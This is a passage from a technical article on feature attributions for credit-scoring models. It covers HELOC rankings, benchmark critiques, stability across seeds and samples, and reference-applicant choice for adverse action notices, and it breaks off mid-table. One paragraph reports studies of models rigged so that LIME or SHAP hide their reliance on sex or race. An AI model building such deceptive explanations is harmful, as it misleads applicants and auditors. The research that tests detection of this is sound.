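Davis and colleagues' main reply is that they expect machine learning to bring larger gains to real lenders, which have more records and more features. They add that even a small gain can be worth a lot, since Americans owed around $300 billion on home-equity lines at the end of 2020. Their expectation of larger gains is plausible, but they did not test it.

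Another reason to doubt that the HELOC result carries over is that the external risk estimate is itself the output of a scoring model, so much of the work of combining the features had already been done. This makes it easier for simple models to do well, as with the single rule that reached 70.71%. A lender building a score from raw records would not have that help.

Recent work with larger public datasets gives the reply some support. *Data Presentation Over Architecture* (2026) uses about 307,000 applications to the lender Home Credit, with more than 120 features and a default rate of about 8%. It attributes most of the predictive power to interactions between income, credit exposure and repayment behaviour rather than to individual features. A model that adds up separate effects misses interactions unless its builders include them. But they can include some and still have a readable model,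 so this does not show how much accuracy a lender would have to give up.

The disagreement is therefore about a gap in performance that each lender can measure by carefully training an additive model and a black box on its own records. If the gap is as small as it is on the HELOC data, the case for the black box is weak.

### Which features ranked highest

The published rankings share several leading features but not their order. Here are the top three from five of them:

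| Model and measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME (Davis and colleagues) | Months since last inquiry | External risk estimate | Card utilisation |
| Neural network, SHAP (Davis and colleagues) | Months since last inquiry | Card utilisation | Average account age |
| Rule-based logistic regression, size of weights (AI Explainability 360) | Months since last inquiry | External risk estimate | Card utilisation |
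| XGBoost, permutation (Kurzelewski and Radzikowski) | External risk estimate | Card utilisation | Share of accounts never late |
| XGBoost without the risk estimate, permutation (Kurzelewski and Radzikowski) | Card utilisation | Share of accounts never late | Months since last late payment |

Card utilisation is in the top three every time. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) ranked features by impurity importance in a random forest, and its top ten again included utilisation, the external risk estimate, the time since the last inquiry and the age of the credit file. This agreement is some evidence that these features carry information about default in these data. It is weaker evidence about any one model, because the studies differ in both model and importance measure. The cleanest comparison is between LIME and SHAP on the same neural network, where one method ranks the external risk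 estimate second and the other ranks it fourth.

The tutorial's ranking can also understate a feature's importance, because it ranks terms by the size of their weights and the external risk estimate appears in four of the 36 terms. The estimate's main term has a weight of 0.654, just behind the 0.680 for having had no inquiry in the past month. For borrowers with an estimate above 75, three more terms apply, with weights that add up to about 0.41. Counting all four terms together could put the estimate first.

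### Leaving out the external risk estimate

Kurzelewski and Radzikowski measured how far this one feature dominates. In their XGBoost model, shuffling the external risk estimate gave an importance of 0.0857. Utilisation came second with 0.0094, about a ninth as much. They then trained a second model without the estimate, and the ranking below it changed as well:

| Feature | Importance with the estimate | Rank | Importance without it | Rank |
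|---|---|---|---|---|
| External risk estimate | 0.0857 | 1 | – | – |
| Card utilisation | 0.0094 | 2 | 0.0250 | 1 |
| Share of accounts never late | 0.0047 | 3 | 0.0168 | 2 |
| Months since last inquiry | 0.0044 | 4 | 0.0013 | 7 |
| Months since last late payment | 0.0036 | 5 | 0.0130 | 3 |
| Average account age | 0.0016 | 8 | 0.0076 | 4 |
| Cards close to their limit | 0.0013 | 10 | 0.0072 | 5 |

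Most of these features gained importance because the estimate contains much of the same information. Kurzelewski and Radzikowski could predict it from the other features with an average error of 5.5%. When the estimate is in the model, a late payment affects the prediction mostly through the estimate, so the late-payment feature itself has little importance. Without the estimate, the model has to use that feature directly.

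The time since the last inquiry instead fell from fourth place to seventh. The model may have used it to refine the estimate, which would make it less useful once the estimate was removed. Chance differences between the two trained models could also explain a change this small.

Kurzelewski and Radzikowski chose the model without the estimate for their explanations because telling applicants that their risk score is poor doesn't tell them what to improve. This is sensible if the lender also uses that model to make its decisions. If the lender decides with the estimate but explains without it, the explanation describes a model that wasn't used to make the decision. Anyone reading a HELOC ranking or comparing two studies needs to know which version of the model was used.

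### Two reference borrowers in the same leaf

An attribution is easy to check by eye when the model is a small tree. In *RbX*, Lemhadri, Li and Hastie (2022) used a HELOC sample of 2,502 borrowers to train a tree that applies at most three tests before giving its prediction. Each branch ends in a leaf, and everyone in a leaf gets the same prediction. They picked one borrower at random, whom the tree gave a 19.1% chance of paying on time, and calculated that borrower's SHAP values using two different reference borrowers, A and B. A and B were in the same leaf, so the difference in predictions to be explained was identical. A negative value below means that the feature lowers the predicted chance of paying on time.

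| Feature | Borrower's value | Tree, reference A | Tree, reference B | Boosted trees, A | Boosted trees, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External risk estimate | 61 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 |
| Months since last inquiry | 0 | −0.23 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.18 |
| Months since oldest account opened | 149 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0 |

In the small tree, both sets of values add up to −0.36, as they should. But the age of the oldest account is irrelevant with reference A and counts against the borrower with reference B.

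The difference comes from the mixed records that SHAP builds by combining some of the borrower's values with some of the reference's. A and B share a leaf because they go the same way at every split on the path to it, but they can still differ at a split that appears only on another path. A mixed record can go down that other path, where A's values and B's can lead to different leaves. Two reference borrowers with the same prediction, or even in the same leaf, can therefore produce different explanations.

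With boosted trees, the feature with the largest value also changed with the reference. It was the recent inquiry for reference A and the external risk estimate for reference B. This comparison covers only one borrower and two references, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

LIME had a different fault in the same test. The small tree uses only six features, but in 46 of 1,000 runs LIME scored an unused feature higher than one of those six. SHAP with a single reference cannot produce this error.

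Lemhadri and colleagues proposed an alternative that needs no reference borrower. It maps the region around the applicant in which the model's decision stays the same, approximates that region with flat boundaries, and ranks features by how far each must change to cross a boundary. For the boosted model, this method ranked the age of the oldest account first among six selected features, while SHAP with reference B gave it a value of zero. Lemhadri and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear right answer for the boosted model against which to judge the two methods.

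### The OpenXAI benchmark

Explanation methods can be checked against a model whose weights are known. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) built a public benchmark, *OpenXAI*, on this idea and included the HELOC data. They trained a logistic regression, took its weights as the correct explanation, and applied each method to 1,000 test borrowers. One of their main measures is feature agreement, the share of the features with the largest weights that the method also ranks highest.

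| Method | Feature agreement | Change in prediction when top features change |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (slope of the output for each feature) | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.076 |
| Gradient times feature value | 0.205 | 0.046 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.045 |
| Random ranking | 0.149 | 0.039 |

On these figures, SHAP is barely better than chance. Later work gives good reasons not to read them that way.

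The problem is that the benchmark uses the weights of a logistic regression as its answer key. The slope for each feature is proportional to its weight, so the gradient method reproduces the key automatically. SHAP also reflects how far the applicant's value is from the average. Suppose utilisation has the largest weight and an applicant's utilisation is exactly average. SHAP correctly assigns utilisation no contribution for this applicant, but the benchmark counts that as an error. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) argue that gradients are unsuitable as the correct answer for methods that divide a prediction among features. They argue that in a linear model, an ideal attribution should be proportional to the weight times the feature's value. The HELOC results fit their argument, because the method that multiplies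 the gradient by the value scored almost the same as SHAP.

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) similarly object that the benchmark compares every borrower's explanation with the same list of weights, although a local explanation should differ between borrowers. For a refusal, the scorecard's subtraction is a better standard than the weights alone, and SHAP is much closer to it.

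The last column of the table records how much the prediction moves after small random changes to the features that the explanation ranks highest, and does not depend on the weights. SHAP did poorly on this test too. But Rawal and colleagues show that the test is close to LIME's own calculation, which fits the model's response to random changes around the applicant. The test therefore puts methods that measure something else at a disadvantage.

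They also checked whether such tests could detect dishonest explanations. They used models that base decisions on a protected trait, such as sex or race, but are rigged so that LIME or SHAP identifies a harmless feature instead. Two tests based on changing the features failed to rate the honest explanation higher in half of the cases. These trials used one German credit dataset and two criminal justice datasets, so they are not direct evidence about HELOC rankings.

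Rawal and colleagues propose a test that uses only real records. It takes the top features in an explanation, finds the borrowers most similar on those features, and checks whether the model gave them the same prediction. The test passed every trial with the rigged models, and *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) continues to use it. However, a feature that the model ignores can pass if it is closely correlated with one that the model uses. This weakness matters for credit data such as HELOC, whose features overlap heavily.

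*EXACT* (2024) warns that the tests in OpenXAI and similar toolkits can also reward explanations that give too much importance to suppressor features. These features have no link to the outcome themselves, but a model uses them to cancel noise in other features. A lender should not conclude from a high score on one of these tests alone that its reasons are accurate.

### Problems with the records

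Some defects in the HELOC data directly affect the explanations. Negative numbers mark missing values: −9 for no bureau record, −8 for no usable accounts or inquiries, and −7 for a condition that does not apply. A borrower who has never paid late therefore has −7 in the column for months since the last late payment. If a model treats the column as ordinary numbers, this borrower's value is close to that of someone who paid late this month.

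Chen and colleagues gave each code its own yes/no feature, whereas the IBM tutorial turned all three into blanks and lost the difference between them. In the LIME plots of Davis and colleagues, both low and high values for months since the last inquiry reduced the predicted risk, but in the tutorial's model, an inquiry within the past month raised it considerably. The low values in the plots could include −7, the code for borrowers with no inquiries, which may explain the discrepancy.

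Kurzelewski and Radzikowski counted 9,871 unique rows among the 10,459. The difference of 588 equals the number of records with no usable values, so the duplicates appear to be blank files rather than borrowers entered twice. Davis and colleagues left blank files out of training, then gave one to their neural network as a stress test, and it predicted a 75% chance of default. LIME ranked the time since the last inquiry as the most important feature for that prediction, although the file contained no information about inquiries. A lender would do better to tell such an applicant that it found no credit record.

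The data dictionary also has a likely mistake. In the IBM tutorial's copy, predicted risk is supposed to fall as the number of accounts ever 60 or more days late rises. A model constrained to follow that rule could not count serious late payments as a sign of risk, and any ranking of its features would reflect the error.

About half the records in the HELOC data are defaults. Resampling may be the cause, but Chen and colleagues describe a population screened in advance for risk, by a rule that FICO did not publish. If resampling is the cause and the ordinary default rate is 5%, a predicted risk of 50% from a HELOC model would correspond to only about 4.6% among ordinary borrowers. Accuracy does not carry over either, since a lender with a 5% default rate could be right 95% of the time by approving everyone. Attributions measured against the average borrower also change, because the average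 borrower in these data is unusually risky.

Some papers describe the HELOC data incorrectly. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* lists income and loan-to-value ratios among the features, and Agarwal and colleagues describe some of the features as demographic, but the data contain none of these. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) includes HELOC among four datasets that researchers often use to study fairness in machine learning, although HELOC does not record race, sex or any other protected trait. The data alone therefore cannot show whether a model or its explanations treat groups defined by these traits differently.

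For adverse action notices, the most important limitation of the HELOC data is that they include no real refusals or lenders' reasons for them. Researchers who set their own cut-off, as Sudjianto and Burakov did in October 2026, can check whether an explanation matches their model, but not whether it matches the reasons a lender gave a real applicant. The models also cannot be trained on outcomes for the people whom lenders turned away between 2000 and 2002, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

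## Experiments on how far the rankings change

Most of the HELOC rankings describe a single trained model. The order could change if the same team retrained the model or reran the explanation software. Possible causes include the random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices), the training sample, the choice among models that predict equally well, the explanation method and the passage of time. The reference applicant also matters, as the two borrowers in the same leaf showed. Some of these changes are noise in the explanation, while others correctly reflect a different model.

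### Measuring agreement

Suppose a lender trains the same kind of model three times with different seeds and gets these importance values, with the ranks in brackets:

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 0.50 (1) | 0.48 (1) | 0.52 (1) |
| Last late payment | 0.20 (2) | 0.20 (2) | 0.17 (3) |
| Recent inquiries | 0.12 (3) | 0.06 (4) | 0.18 (2) |
| Account age | 0.10 (4) | 0.10 (3) | 0.10 (4) |

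Researchers use four main measures to describe such differences:

- **Coefficient of variation.** This is the standard deviation of a feature's importance divided by its mean. It is 0.04 for utilisation, 0.5 for inquiries and 0 for account age.
- **Top-k overlap.** This is the share of the k highest features that two rankings have in common. Runs 1 and 3 share one of their top two, or 50%. A variant, the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list, which gives one third.
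- **Rank correlation.** Kendall's tau takes every pair of features, subtracts the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, and divides by the total. Runs 1 and 2 agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones −1.
- **Kendall's W.** This covers any number of rankings at once and runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

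The formula for W is

W = 12S / [m² (n³ − n)]

where m is the number of rankings and n the number of features. To get S, add up each feature's ranks, then sum the squared distances of these totals from their average. Here the totals are 3, 7, 9 and 11, their average is 7.5, S is 35 and W is 0.78.

Values and ranks need separate measures. The importance of account age, for example, never changes, but its rank does because inquiries move past it in the ranking. W can also be high when part of a long list is unstable. If six adjacent features in a ranking of 79 were shuffled at random in every run, W would still be above 0.999.

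### Explaining one model repeatedly

The simplest test is to run the explanation again with the same model and applicant, so that any change must come from the explanation software. LIME's coefficients vary between runs because it draws new artificial applicants each time. Visani and colleagues devised two indices to measure this variation and tried them on a boosted-tree model built from 56,311 Italian loan records. They ran LIME ten times on one applicant and kept seven features each time. The first index compares the chosen features in all 45 pairs of runs, so two runs that share five of their seven features score 71%. The second compares the coefficients and counts two as equal if their 95% confidence intervals overlap.

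With well-chosen settings, LIME gave consistent explanations, with the applicant's credit bureau score and the number of months with unpaid instalments in the past year as the top features. When the neighbourhood width and penalty were poorly chosen, the explanation changed from run to run. The second index can overstate LIME's stability when the coefficients are noisy, because their confidence intervals are wide and overlap easily.

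In *Unwrapping Black-Box Models*, a Bank of Spain study, Tejero (2022) also found that LIME's settings affected its explanations more than chance did. Tejero trained a neural network with 19 features on about 3.2 million Spanish mortgages, of which 0.61% were in default a year later. LIME's coefficients were fairly stable across 1,000 runs on one loan. But the borrower's age dropped out of the explanation when Tejero divided the numerical features into ten bands. Requesting a longer list of features changed all but the top two, apparently because the software switches to another selection method when the user requests more than six.

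SHAP values also vary between runs when the software samples feature orders instead of trying them all. In 20 runs on one mortgage with the same comparison borrowers, the loan's origination had an average contribution of −0.0447 and a standard deviation of 0.0096, over a fifth of the average's size. More sampling reduces this noise. For example, averaging 16 independent runs would make the standard deviation a quarter as large.

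Credit files also contain small errors, such as rounded incomes or inquiries that appear late. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose a stability index for this case. They keep the model fixed, make 20 copies of an applicant's record with about 3% random noise in the numerical features, and compare the attributions:

index = 1 − (average weighted change in the attributions) / (weighted size of the original attributions)

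Each feature's weight is proportional to one divided by its rank, so the second feature counts half as much as the first. A score of 1 means nothing changed, and negative results count as 0. The figures below are averages for 100 applicants from German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. CatBoost and LightGBM, like XGBoost, are programs for boosted trees.

| Model | Index with SHAP | Index with LIME |
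|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.973 | 0.791 |
| CatBoost | 0.969 | 0.713 |
| LightGBM | 0.930 | 0.636 |
| XGBoost | 0.894 | 0.654 |

The SHAP scores look high partly because 13 of the 20 features are categorical, and the test leaves those unchanged. LIME's lower scores probably reflect, in part, its own variation between runs. A smooth model also scores well because small changes to its inputs hardly affect its output. Across the three datasets that Văduva and colleagues used, the index for the random forest had a correlation of 0.72 with the stability of the model's predictions. For the boosted trees, the correlation was between 0.33 and 0.44, so the index adds more information there.

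The index also measures the sizes of the attributions rather than their order. Suppose an applicant's two attributions are 1.05 and 1.00, and a little noise swaps the values. The index is 0.95, higher than XGBoost's average, but the main reason for the refusal has changed.

### A hundred seeds

*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) examines the effect of changing only the training seed. The data cover 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan from April to September 2005, and the outcome is default in October. The researchers trained 100 XGBoost models with identical settings and different seeds. Each tree could use only a random 80% of the columns, so the seed affected which columns were available for each split.

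All 100 models predicted about equally well, with AUCs from 0.774 to 0.781. The credit limit ranked first in 96 of them and second in the other four, and the least important columns also kept their ranks. Ranks in the middle varied much more. One column, which marks customers who used revolving credit in August, took 25 different ranks between 15th and 61st.

Kendall's W was 0.98 for all 79 columns, 0.93 for the top five and 0.34 for six columns in the middle. The 0.98 is weak evidence of agreement in the middle of the list, for the reason given above. The 0.34 probably understates agreement there, because the researchers picked the six columns whose ranks varied most.

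The 79 columns come from only 23 features, because every category has its own yes/no column. August's repayment status is spread over several columns, and the columns for July and September probably contain much of the same information. A tree can often use one in place of another with little loss of accuracy. Ranking each month's columns together might give steadier results, but the experiment did not test this.

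The software can calculate SHAP values for trees exactly, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain the 25-rank difference. More likely, the models relied on the August column to different degrees, and each ranking was a fair account of its own model.

The study advises lenders to take special care with middle-ranked features, testing their stability before citing them to customers as reasons for refusal. The test is worth doing, but a lender that left these features out could hide the real reason for a decision. A feature that ranks 40th across all customers may be the main reason for refusing one of them, as with the bankruptcy flag described earlier. The study compared only global rankings, so it doesn't show how often the main reasons for an individual decision would change with the seed.

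### Different training samples

A lender's training data are one sample of possible borrowers and usually contain few defaulters. Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025), in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, tested how this affects model explanations on four public datasets with between 1,000 and 112,915 records. (One of them is called Home Equity but is not the HELOC data.) They drew 25 training samples at each of eight default rates from 1% to 30%. On every sample they trained logistic regressions, random forests, XGBoost models and neural networks, and explained the predictions for the same 300 test applicants each time.

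Both SHAP and LIME values varied more when defaulters were rare, especially at default rates of 1% and 3%. LIME's coefficient of variation was generally lower than SHAP's. The ranks followed a less regular pattern. On two of the datasets, the SHAP ranks did not become steadily less stable as defaults became rarer.

The design makes it hard to separate the effect of the default rate from the effect of the number of defaulters. All samples from one dataset have the same size, so a lower rate means fewer defaulters. For the smallest dataset, a training sample of about 700 records would contain 210 defaulters at the 30% rate and seven at the 1% rate. Every sample at 30% also includes all the available defaulters, whereas two samples at 1% would have almost none in common. A bank with a million borrowers and a 1% default rate has 10,000 defaulters, so its rankings could be much steadier than these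 results suggest.

Ballegeer and colleagues also trained cost-sensitive models, which weight each mistake by the money it would lose. Approving a defaulter costs 75% of the loan, so one large bad loan counts as much as many small ones. These models gave less stable SHAP and LIME values than ordinary models at every default rate. Ballegeer and colleagues suggest that a feature's importance in these models depends on loan sizes as well as on who defaults. If a few large defaults carry that much weight, the values may depend on which of them are in the sample.

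Whether the savings justify less stable explanations depends on how the lender measures costs. When each mistake counts in proportion to the predicted probability, the cost-sensitive XGBoost model cut costs by 55% from a baseline that gives everyone the average risk, compared with 29% for the ordinary model. When only the final yes/no predictions count, the savings were 49.1% and 47.5%, so a lender that cares mainly about its final decisions would accept less stable explanations for a gain of only 1.6 percentage points. Cost-sensitive training also lowered the AUC from 0.837 to 0.803.

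### Models that predict equally well

The hundred Taiwanese models had nearly the same AUC but ranked many features differently. Equally accurate models can differ more than these did, since they all used the same algorithm, settings and columns.

A small example shows how much such models can differ. Suppose two late-payment features, A and B, each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. One model adds A + B to the log-odds of default, a second adds 2A and a third adds 2B. The outputs of the first two have a correlation of 0.97, so these models would rank most borrowers in much the same way, even though the second does not use B.

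For an applicant with A = 1 and B = 2, the first model adds 3 to the log-odds, mostly from B. The second adds 2, all from A, and the third adds 4, all from B. If the lender refuses anyone above 2.5, it would approve this applicant under the second model and refuse them under the other two. The models give different results for this applicant, so their explanations should differ too. An explanation method that gave all three the same ranking would be wrong about at least one.

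The same problem could occur in the HELOC data because its features overlap, but the published rankings differ in too many ways at once to show how large the problem is.

*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* suggests averaging rankings over many models to get a more robust picture of the features' contributions. This is a good idea for a developer who wants to know which patterns the data support, but it does not work as an explanation of one deployed model. In the example, the average of the three models is A + B. If the lender uses the second model, which never scored B, an averaged explanation could still give B as a reason. An adverse action notice may not cite a factor that the model did not score.

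Averaging the SHAP values does work if the lender also averages the models' log-odds. When all the models use the same reference applicants, the average of their SHAP values exactly explains their average log-odds. A lender that scored every applicant with the mean log-odds of all 100 Taiwanese models could therefore truthfully give reasons based on the averaged SHAP values. The lender would have a larger model to run and check, but a different set of 100 seeds would probably change the reasons much less than a new seed changes those from a single model.

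A lender with only one model can still tell whether a ranking changes because of sampling in the explanation method or because of retraining. The first step is to repeat the explanation on the same model, with more sampling if the ranking changes. The lender can then retrain the model, and any variation that remains between the rankings comes from the models. More SHAP or LIME runs cannot remove that variation, but a larger training sample, fewer overlapping features or an averaged model might.

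### LIME against SHAP

Different methods can also disagree about one fixed model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) calls this the disagreement problem, and its tests include a neural network, a logistic regression and a random forest trained on German Credit. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025) later used several methods to explain a random forest on the same data. Three versions of SHAP ranked the same ten features highest, and LIME's top ten included six of them. This version of the data has 23 features, so six is not much more than the average of about four that two random lists of ten would share.

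*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), which studied the review of transactions instead of loans, found higher agreement relative to chance. With 111 features available, LIME and SHAP shared 41% of those they cited. For the HELOC neural network described earlier, they shared two of the top three features.

Tejero found a sharper conflict in the Spanish mortgages. On average over 4,000 loans, LIME ranked the loan's status as the second most important feature, while SHAP gave it very little importance. The status also ranked second when features were judged by how well each predicts default on its own, and by how much accuracy falls without it. Tejero concludes that SHAP failed to capture the influence of a very relevant feature.

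A less damaging explanation may be that nearly all mortgages have the same status. An unusual status could then be decisive for a few borrowers while the feature's global SHAP value stayed small, as with the bankruptcy flag. LIME's score for a category is the weight of belonging to it, which can be large for everyone. Checking the SHAP values of borrowers with an unusual status would show whether SHAP failed to detect the feature's effect or averaging hid it.

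Disagreement between LIME and SHAP is not enough to show that either describes the model incorrectly. But because they can disagree, a lender can change its stated reasons by switching methods, without changing the model or the decision. The lender should therefore choose a method based on what it measures, before seeing which reasons it produces.

### From year to year

Lenders retrain their models as borrowers and the economy change. John (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, trained successive XGBoost models on lending data covering 2015 to 2024 and compared their SHAP rankings. Kendall's tau between consecutive years' rankings ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. The Jaccard index for the top ten features was never below 0.82, so at least nine of the ten stayed the same from one year to the next. Income and employment status became more important during downturns,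 and the credit score became less important.

This is weak evidence about real lending. The data appear to be simulated, including the recession of 2020 and 2021. Each model also learned from all the earlier years, so the last two models shared eight of at most nine years of training data. That alone would keep their rankings similar. But some of the change may be unrelated to time. John does not report how much the rankings vary between seeds within a year. A clearer test would be to train several models on each year's borrowers alone and check whether rankings differ more between years than within them.

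John also proposes ways to make the explanations more stable. One is to update the reference borrowers as the population changes, which seems reasonable if the lender wants to compare applicants with current borrowers. Another is to adjust the attributions when they move far from past patterns, but this could hide a real change in the model. If a retrained model starts to penalise unemployment more heavily during a recession, applicants should see that in the reasons they are given, even though it makes the ranking less stable.

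### Stable rankings that are wrong

A ranking can be perfectly stable and explain nothing about the model. A list of features in alphabetical order, for example, would be the same for every seed, sample and year, so it would get a perfect score on every measure in this section. Visani and colleagues note that their indices show only whether LIME's runs agree, and that the explanations may still be far from what the model does.

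A method can also look consistent because it gives many people similar reasons. In the transaction study, LIME's explanations together included only 34 of the 111 features, while SHAP's included 89. LIME could have identified the few features that matter or missed what was particular to each case, and a stability score does not show which.

Ayad and colleagues compared feature importance methods on 24 simulated datasets, each with two features and a known rule for the outcome. The three versions of SHAP agreed closely with one another but were the furthest from the known answers. In half of the datasets, the outcome depended equally on both features, but SHAP tended to give the first more importance. The trained decision trees also used the two features somewhat unevenly, so they may account for part of the error. In the other half, only the first feature determined the outcome, but the reference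 answers gave the second some importance whenever the two were correlated. A method that correctly ignored the second feature would therefore score worse. The simulations probably overstate SHAP's errors, but they show that methods can agree without being accurate.

The Taiwanese experiment may contain a more practical example. The credit limit is a single column, whereas each month's repayment status is split into several, which divides its importance among them. If the researchers had ranked each month's status as one feature, the most recent month might have come ahead of the credit limit. All 100 models used the same columns, so the limit would keep coming first whether or not it was the most important feature. Retraining reveals only the errors that vary from run to run. To find the others, a lender has to change the choices that all its runs share, such as how it splits features into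 columns, or compare the explanation with the deployed model's output.

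## How the comparison applicant changes the reasons

Changing the reference applicant can change the reasons given for the same prediction, as the example of the two HELOC borrowers in the same leaf showed. An attribution is therefore always relative to the chosen reference applicant.

Everyday explanations also depend on a comparison. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Miller, which found that people explain an event by contrasting it with something that did not happen. An applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" can mean "when most people are approved" or "when someone with a file like mine was approved", and the two questions can have different correct answers.

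Merrick and Taly describe a model that recommends a job applicant to a moving company only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. Of the applicants, 90% are male and 50% are good lifters. For a man who lifts well, filling in absent features from the whole population gives a score of 0.05 to sex and 0.45 to lifting, although the model treats the two features identically. Sex scores low because most of the other applicants are also male. Similarly, a missed payment scores low when most of the reference applicants have missed one too.

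### The two methods in the Regulation B commentary

Even with a scorecard, a lender needs a comparison to select its reasons. The CFPB's official commentary describes two acceptable methods. The lender can identify the features on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or it can use the average of all applicants instead. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either one.

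Suppose the lender applies both methods to the homeowner from the scorecard example, who earned 90 points but needed 140. The averages below are made up.

| Feature | Homeowner's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 20 | 38 | 18 | 52 | 32 |
| Last late payment | 55 | 66 | 11 | 62 | 7 |
| Recent inquiries | 15 | 38 | 23 | 34 | 19 |
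| Total | 90 | 142 | 52 | 148 | 58 |

Inquiries rank first when the applicant is compared with people who barely passed, and utilisation ranks first in the other comparison. In this example, many of the people who barely passed also use their cards heavily and got through because they had few inquiries. Both orders come from methods in the commentary, so requiring other methods to give results "substantially similar to either" leaves lenders a lot of room.

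With a scorecard, comparing the homeowner with the average of a group of applicants gives the same result as comparing the homeowner with each member and averaging the results. The two methods generally give different results for a black-box model, so the lender must decide whether to use one constructed profile or many real applicants, as well as which applicants to include in the group.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

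Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, set out a procedure for black-box models. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo. The steps are:

1. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
2. Subtract the reference applicant's log-odds of default from the declined applicant's.
3. Combine strongly correlated features into blocks, such as one for all the measures of late payment.
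4. Starting from the reference applicant's record, switch one block at a time to the declined applicant's values and note how much the log-odds change. Average each block's changes over all possible orders, as SHAP does.
5. Give the blocks with the largest contributions as the reasons.

The procedure needs the model's output for every combination of switched and unswitched blocks. Five blocks require 32 outputs, while ten features switched separately require 1,024.

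Nair and colleagues tried it on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers, refusing anyone with a predicted default probability above 25%. Their reference was a favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of each feature, with a default probability of 1.6%. They explained two refusals:

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of default | 29.4% | 85.8% |
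| Age of credit history | 1.93 | 1.79 |
| Inquiries | 1.17 | 0 |
| Late payments | 0 | 4.48 |
| Balances | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| Utilisation | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Total gap in log-odds | 3.24 | 5.91 |

Combining the features matters for the second applicant. When Nair and colleagues ranked all ten separately, the top two were the number of accounts at least 30 days late and the amount past due. A notice with two reasons would have listed the same problem twice and left out the age of the credit history.

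With such a favourable reference, the attribution explains much more than why the first applicant was rejected. The cut-off of 25% corresponds to log-odds of −1.10, and this applicant's log-odds were −0.88, so they missed approval by about 0.22. The attribution explains a gap of 3.24, roughly 15 times as large. Most of that gap is the difference between the cut-off and an excellent borrower, whom the applicant did not need to match to be approved.

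The procedure works with any reference, and Nair and colleagues discuss several. A common practice is to set every feature at or near its best value, though they consider a percentile such as the median more reasonable. The closest point on the approval boundary would show applicants the smallest change they need to make, but that boundary is only an estimate, and the lender might struggle to explain to customers why their references differ. The search for the closest point can also be limited to features that applicants can readily change. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference, so even choosing between zero, the mean and the median can change an attribution.

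### A simulation with known risks

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often the choice of reference changes the leading reason. They generated credit records from a known formula for the log-odds of default, so they could compare the reasons derived from a trained model with those derived from the formula. Each record has six blocks: revolving credit (card limit, balance and utilisation), delinquency, age of the credit file, credit seeking (inquiries and new accounts), instalment debt and public records. They ran the simulation five times, each time generating 300,000 records, training a boosted-tree model and refusing the riskiest 20% of applicants.

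Sudjianto and Burakov explained 400 refusals per run. They compared each declined applicant with 50 reference applicants who had narrowly passed, with log-odds no more than 0.3 below the cut-off. Between 2,199 and 2,564 people in each run met this condition. They picked the 50 either at random or by taking those who shared the most leaves with the declined applicant in the model's trees. The table gives the share of refusals in which each block was the leading reason.

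| Leading reason | True formula, random references | Trained model, random references | Trained model, similar references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 56% | 57% | 51% |
| Revolving credit | 23% | 26% | 33% |
| Credit seeking | 8% | 7% | 9% |
| Public record | 7% | 6% | 5% |
| File age | 6% | 5% | 1% |
| Instalment debt | 0% | 0% | 1% |

With the same references, the trained model and the true formula gave the same leading reason for 93.2% of declined applicants. Replacing the random references with similar ones changed the leading reason for 32%. The shares in the table change much less because many of these changes cancel out. For example, the leading reason changed from delinquency to revolving credit for 11% of applicants and the other way for 5%.

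The 93.2% is probably higher than a real lender could expect. The model's AUC was between 0.863 and 0.869, almost the same as the true formula's, and real borrowers do not follow a formula that a model can learn so well. Some of the 32% may be chance, since a second random draw of 50 people would also change some leading reasons. Merrick and Taly's method puts confidence intervals on attributions, which would help to estimate how much of the 32% is chance.

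Retraining can also change the reasons indirectly, by changing which applicants serve as references. Sudjianto and Burakov trained two more models, one with LightGBM and one with CatBoost. When refused applicants were compared with the same reference applicants as before, the new models gave the same leading reason as the original for 94% to 97% of refusals. But at the same approval rate, the LightGBM model would have refused 13% of those reference applicants, and the CatBoost model 18% to 22%.

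### One applicant, two leading reasons

Sudjianto and Burakov examine one declined applicant in detail. They chose the applicant with the largest shift among those whose leading reason moved from delinquency to revolving credit, so the example is extreme. The figures for the references are averages over 50 people.

| | Applicant | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 53% | 53% | 27% |
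| Card limit | $30,809 | $15,936 | $29,493 |
| Card balance | $16,229 | $8,176 | $8,089 |
| Accounts 30 or more days late | 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Accounts 90 or more days late | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Age of oldest account | 294 months | 81 months | 181 months |

The two sets of references produce these attributions:

| Block | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|
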